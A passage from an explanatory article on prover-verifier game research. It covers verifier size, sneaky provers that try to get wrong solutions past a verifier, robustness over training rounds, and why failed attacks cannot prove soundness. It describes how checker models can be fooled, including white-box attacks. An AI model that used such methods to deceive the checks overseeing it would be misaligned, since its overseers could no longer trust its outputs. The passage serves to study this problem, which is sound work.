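Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a verifier this weak may be fundamentally unable to check solutions. In the theorem's terms, no rule that the verifier can represent would then have zero loss. The failure at equal size needs another explanation, because a larger verifier should be able to represent every rule that a smaller one can. The researchers suggest that a sneaky prover very similar to the verifier can more easily simulate its mistakes. They also acknowledge that poor settings may have caused both failures, because they tuned the data mix only at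 relative size 1/1,000.

When the prover's reward was the verifier's score alone, the gain in robustness over the rounds also depended on verifier size. Verifiers between about 1/300 and 1/100 of the prover's size gained the most, and those at 1/1,000 or below, or at equal size, gained less. The researchers also attacked two of the resulting sets of verifiers using the signed and gated rewards. Verifiers from later rounds were more robust in some cases but not in others, so learning to resist one kind of attacker did not reliably protect against the rest.

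Other experiments also show that a verifier can be too small. In Hammond and Adam-Day's graph-comparison task, only the larger verifier networks learned to solve the problem with a prover's help. In preliminary tests of the translator game, training with a verifier of half a billion parameters brought little visible improvement in legibility, so the researchers used one three times as large.

Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers on solutions already generated by the helpful prover. They took up to 2,560 solutions to each problem, drew equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, and checked whether the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. The test is harder with large samples because they are more likely to include a wrong solution that outscores every correct one. If 1 in 500 wrong solutions did so, a sample with 5 wrong solutions would include one 1 per cent of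 the time, and a sample with 500 would include one 63 per cent of the time. Accuracy rose in later rounds, but each round paired a new verifier with solutions from a new prover, so the solutions may also have become easier to judge.

### What a failed attack shows

One wrong solution that the verifier accepts is enough to disprove soundness, but failed attacks can't prove it, however many there are. Anil and colleagues accept that false proofs may exist and merely be hard to find. Their search starts from one message and improves it step by step, so it can miss a different message that would fool the verifier.

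If an attack fails on 500 randomly chosen no-instances, its success rate on such instances is below about 0.6 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. That limit applies only to this attack, and a stronger one might succeed on many of the same instances.

The number of steps an attacker needs is still useful, because it measures how hard the verifier is to fool. Kirchner and colleagues interpret their results this way. If an exploit takes longer to find in round 4 than in round 1, someone training a similar attacker would need more computing power.

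Their criterion for success also hides cases where the verifier fails on only some problems. Suppose correct solutions score 1.5 on average, and an attacker's wrong solutions score 1.5 on one problem in ten and −1 on the rest. The attacker's average is −0.75, so the attack counts as a failure even though the verifier is badly wrong on a tenth of the problems.

The attackers in these tests also learned only from the verifier's scores. Kirchner and colleagues say a fuller evaluation would include common attacks from research on language-model security, including white-box attacks, which use the verifier's weights to find inputs that fool it.
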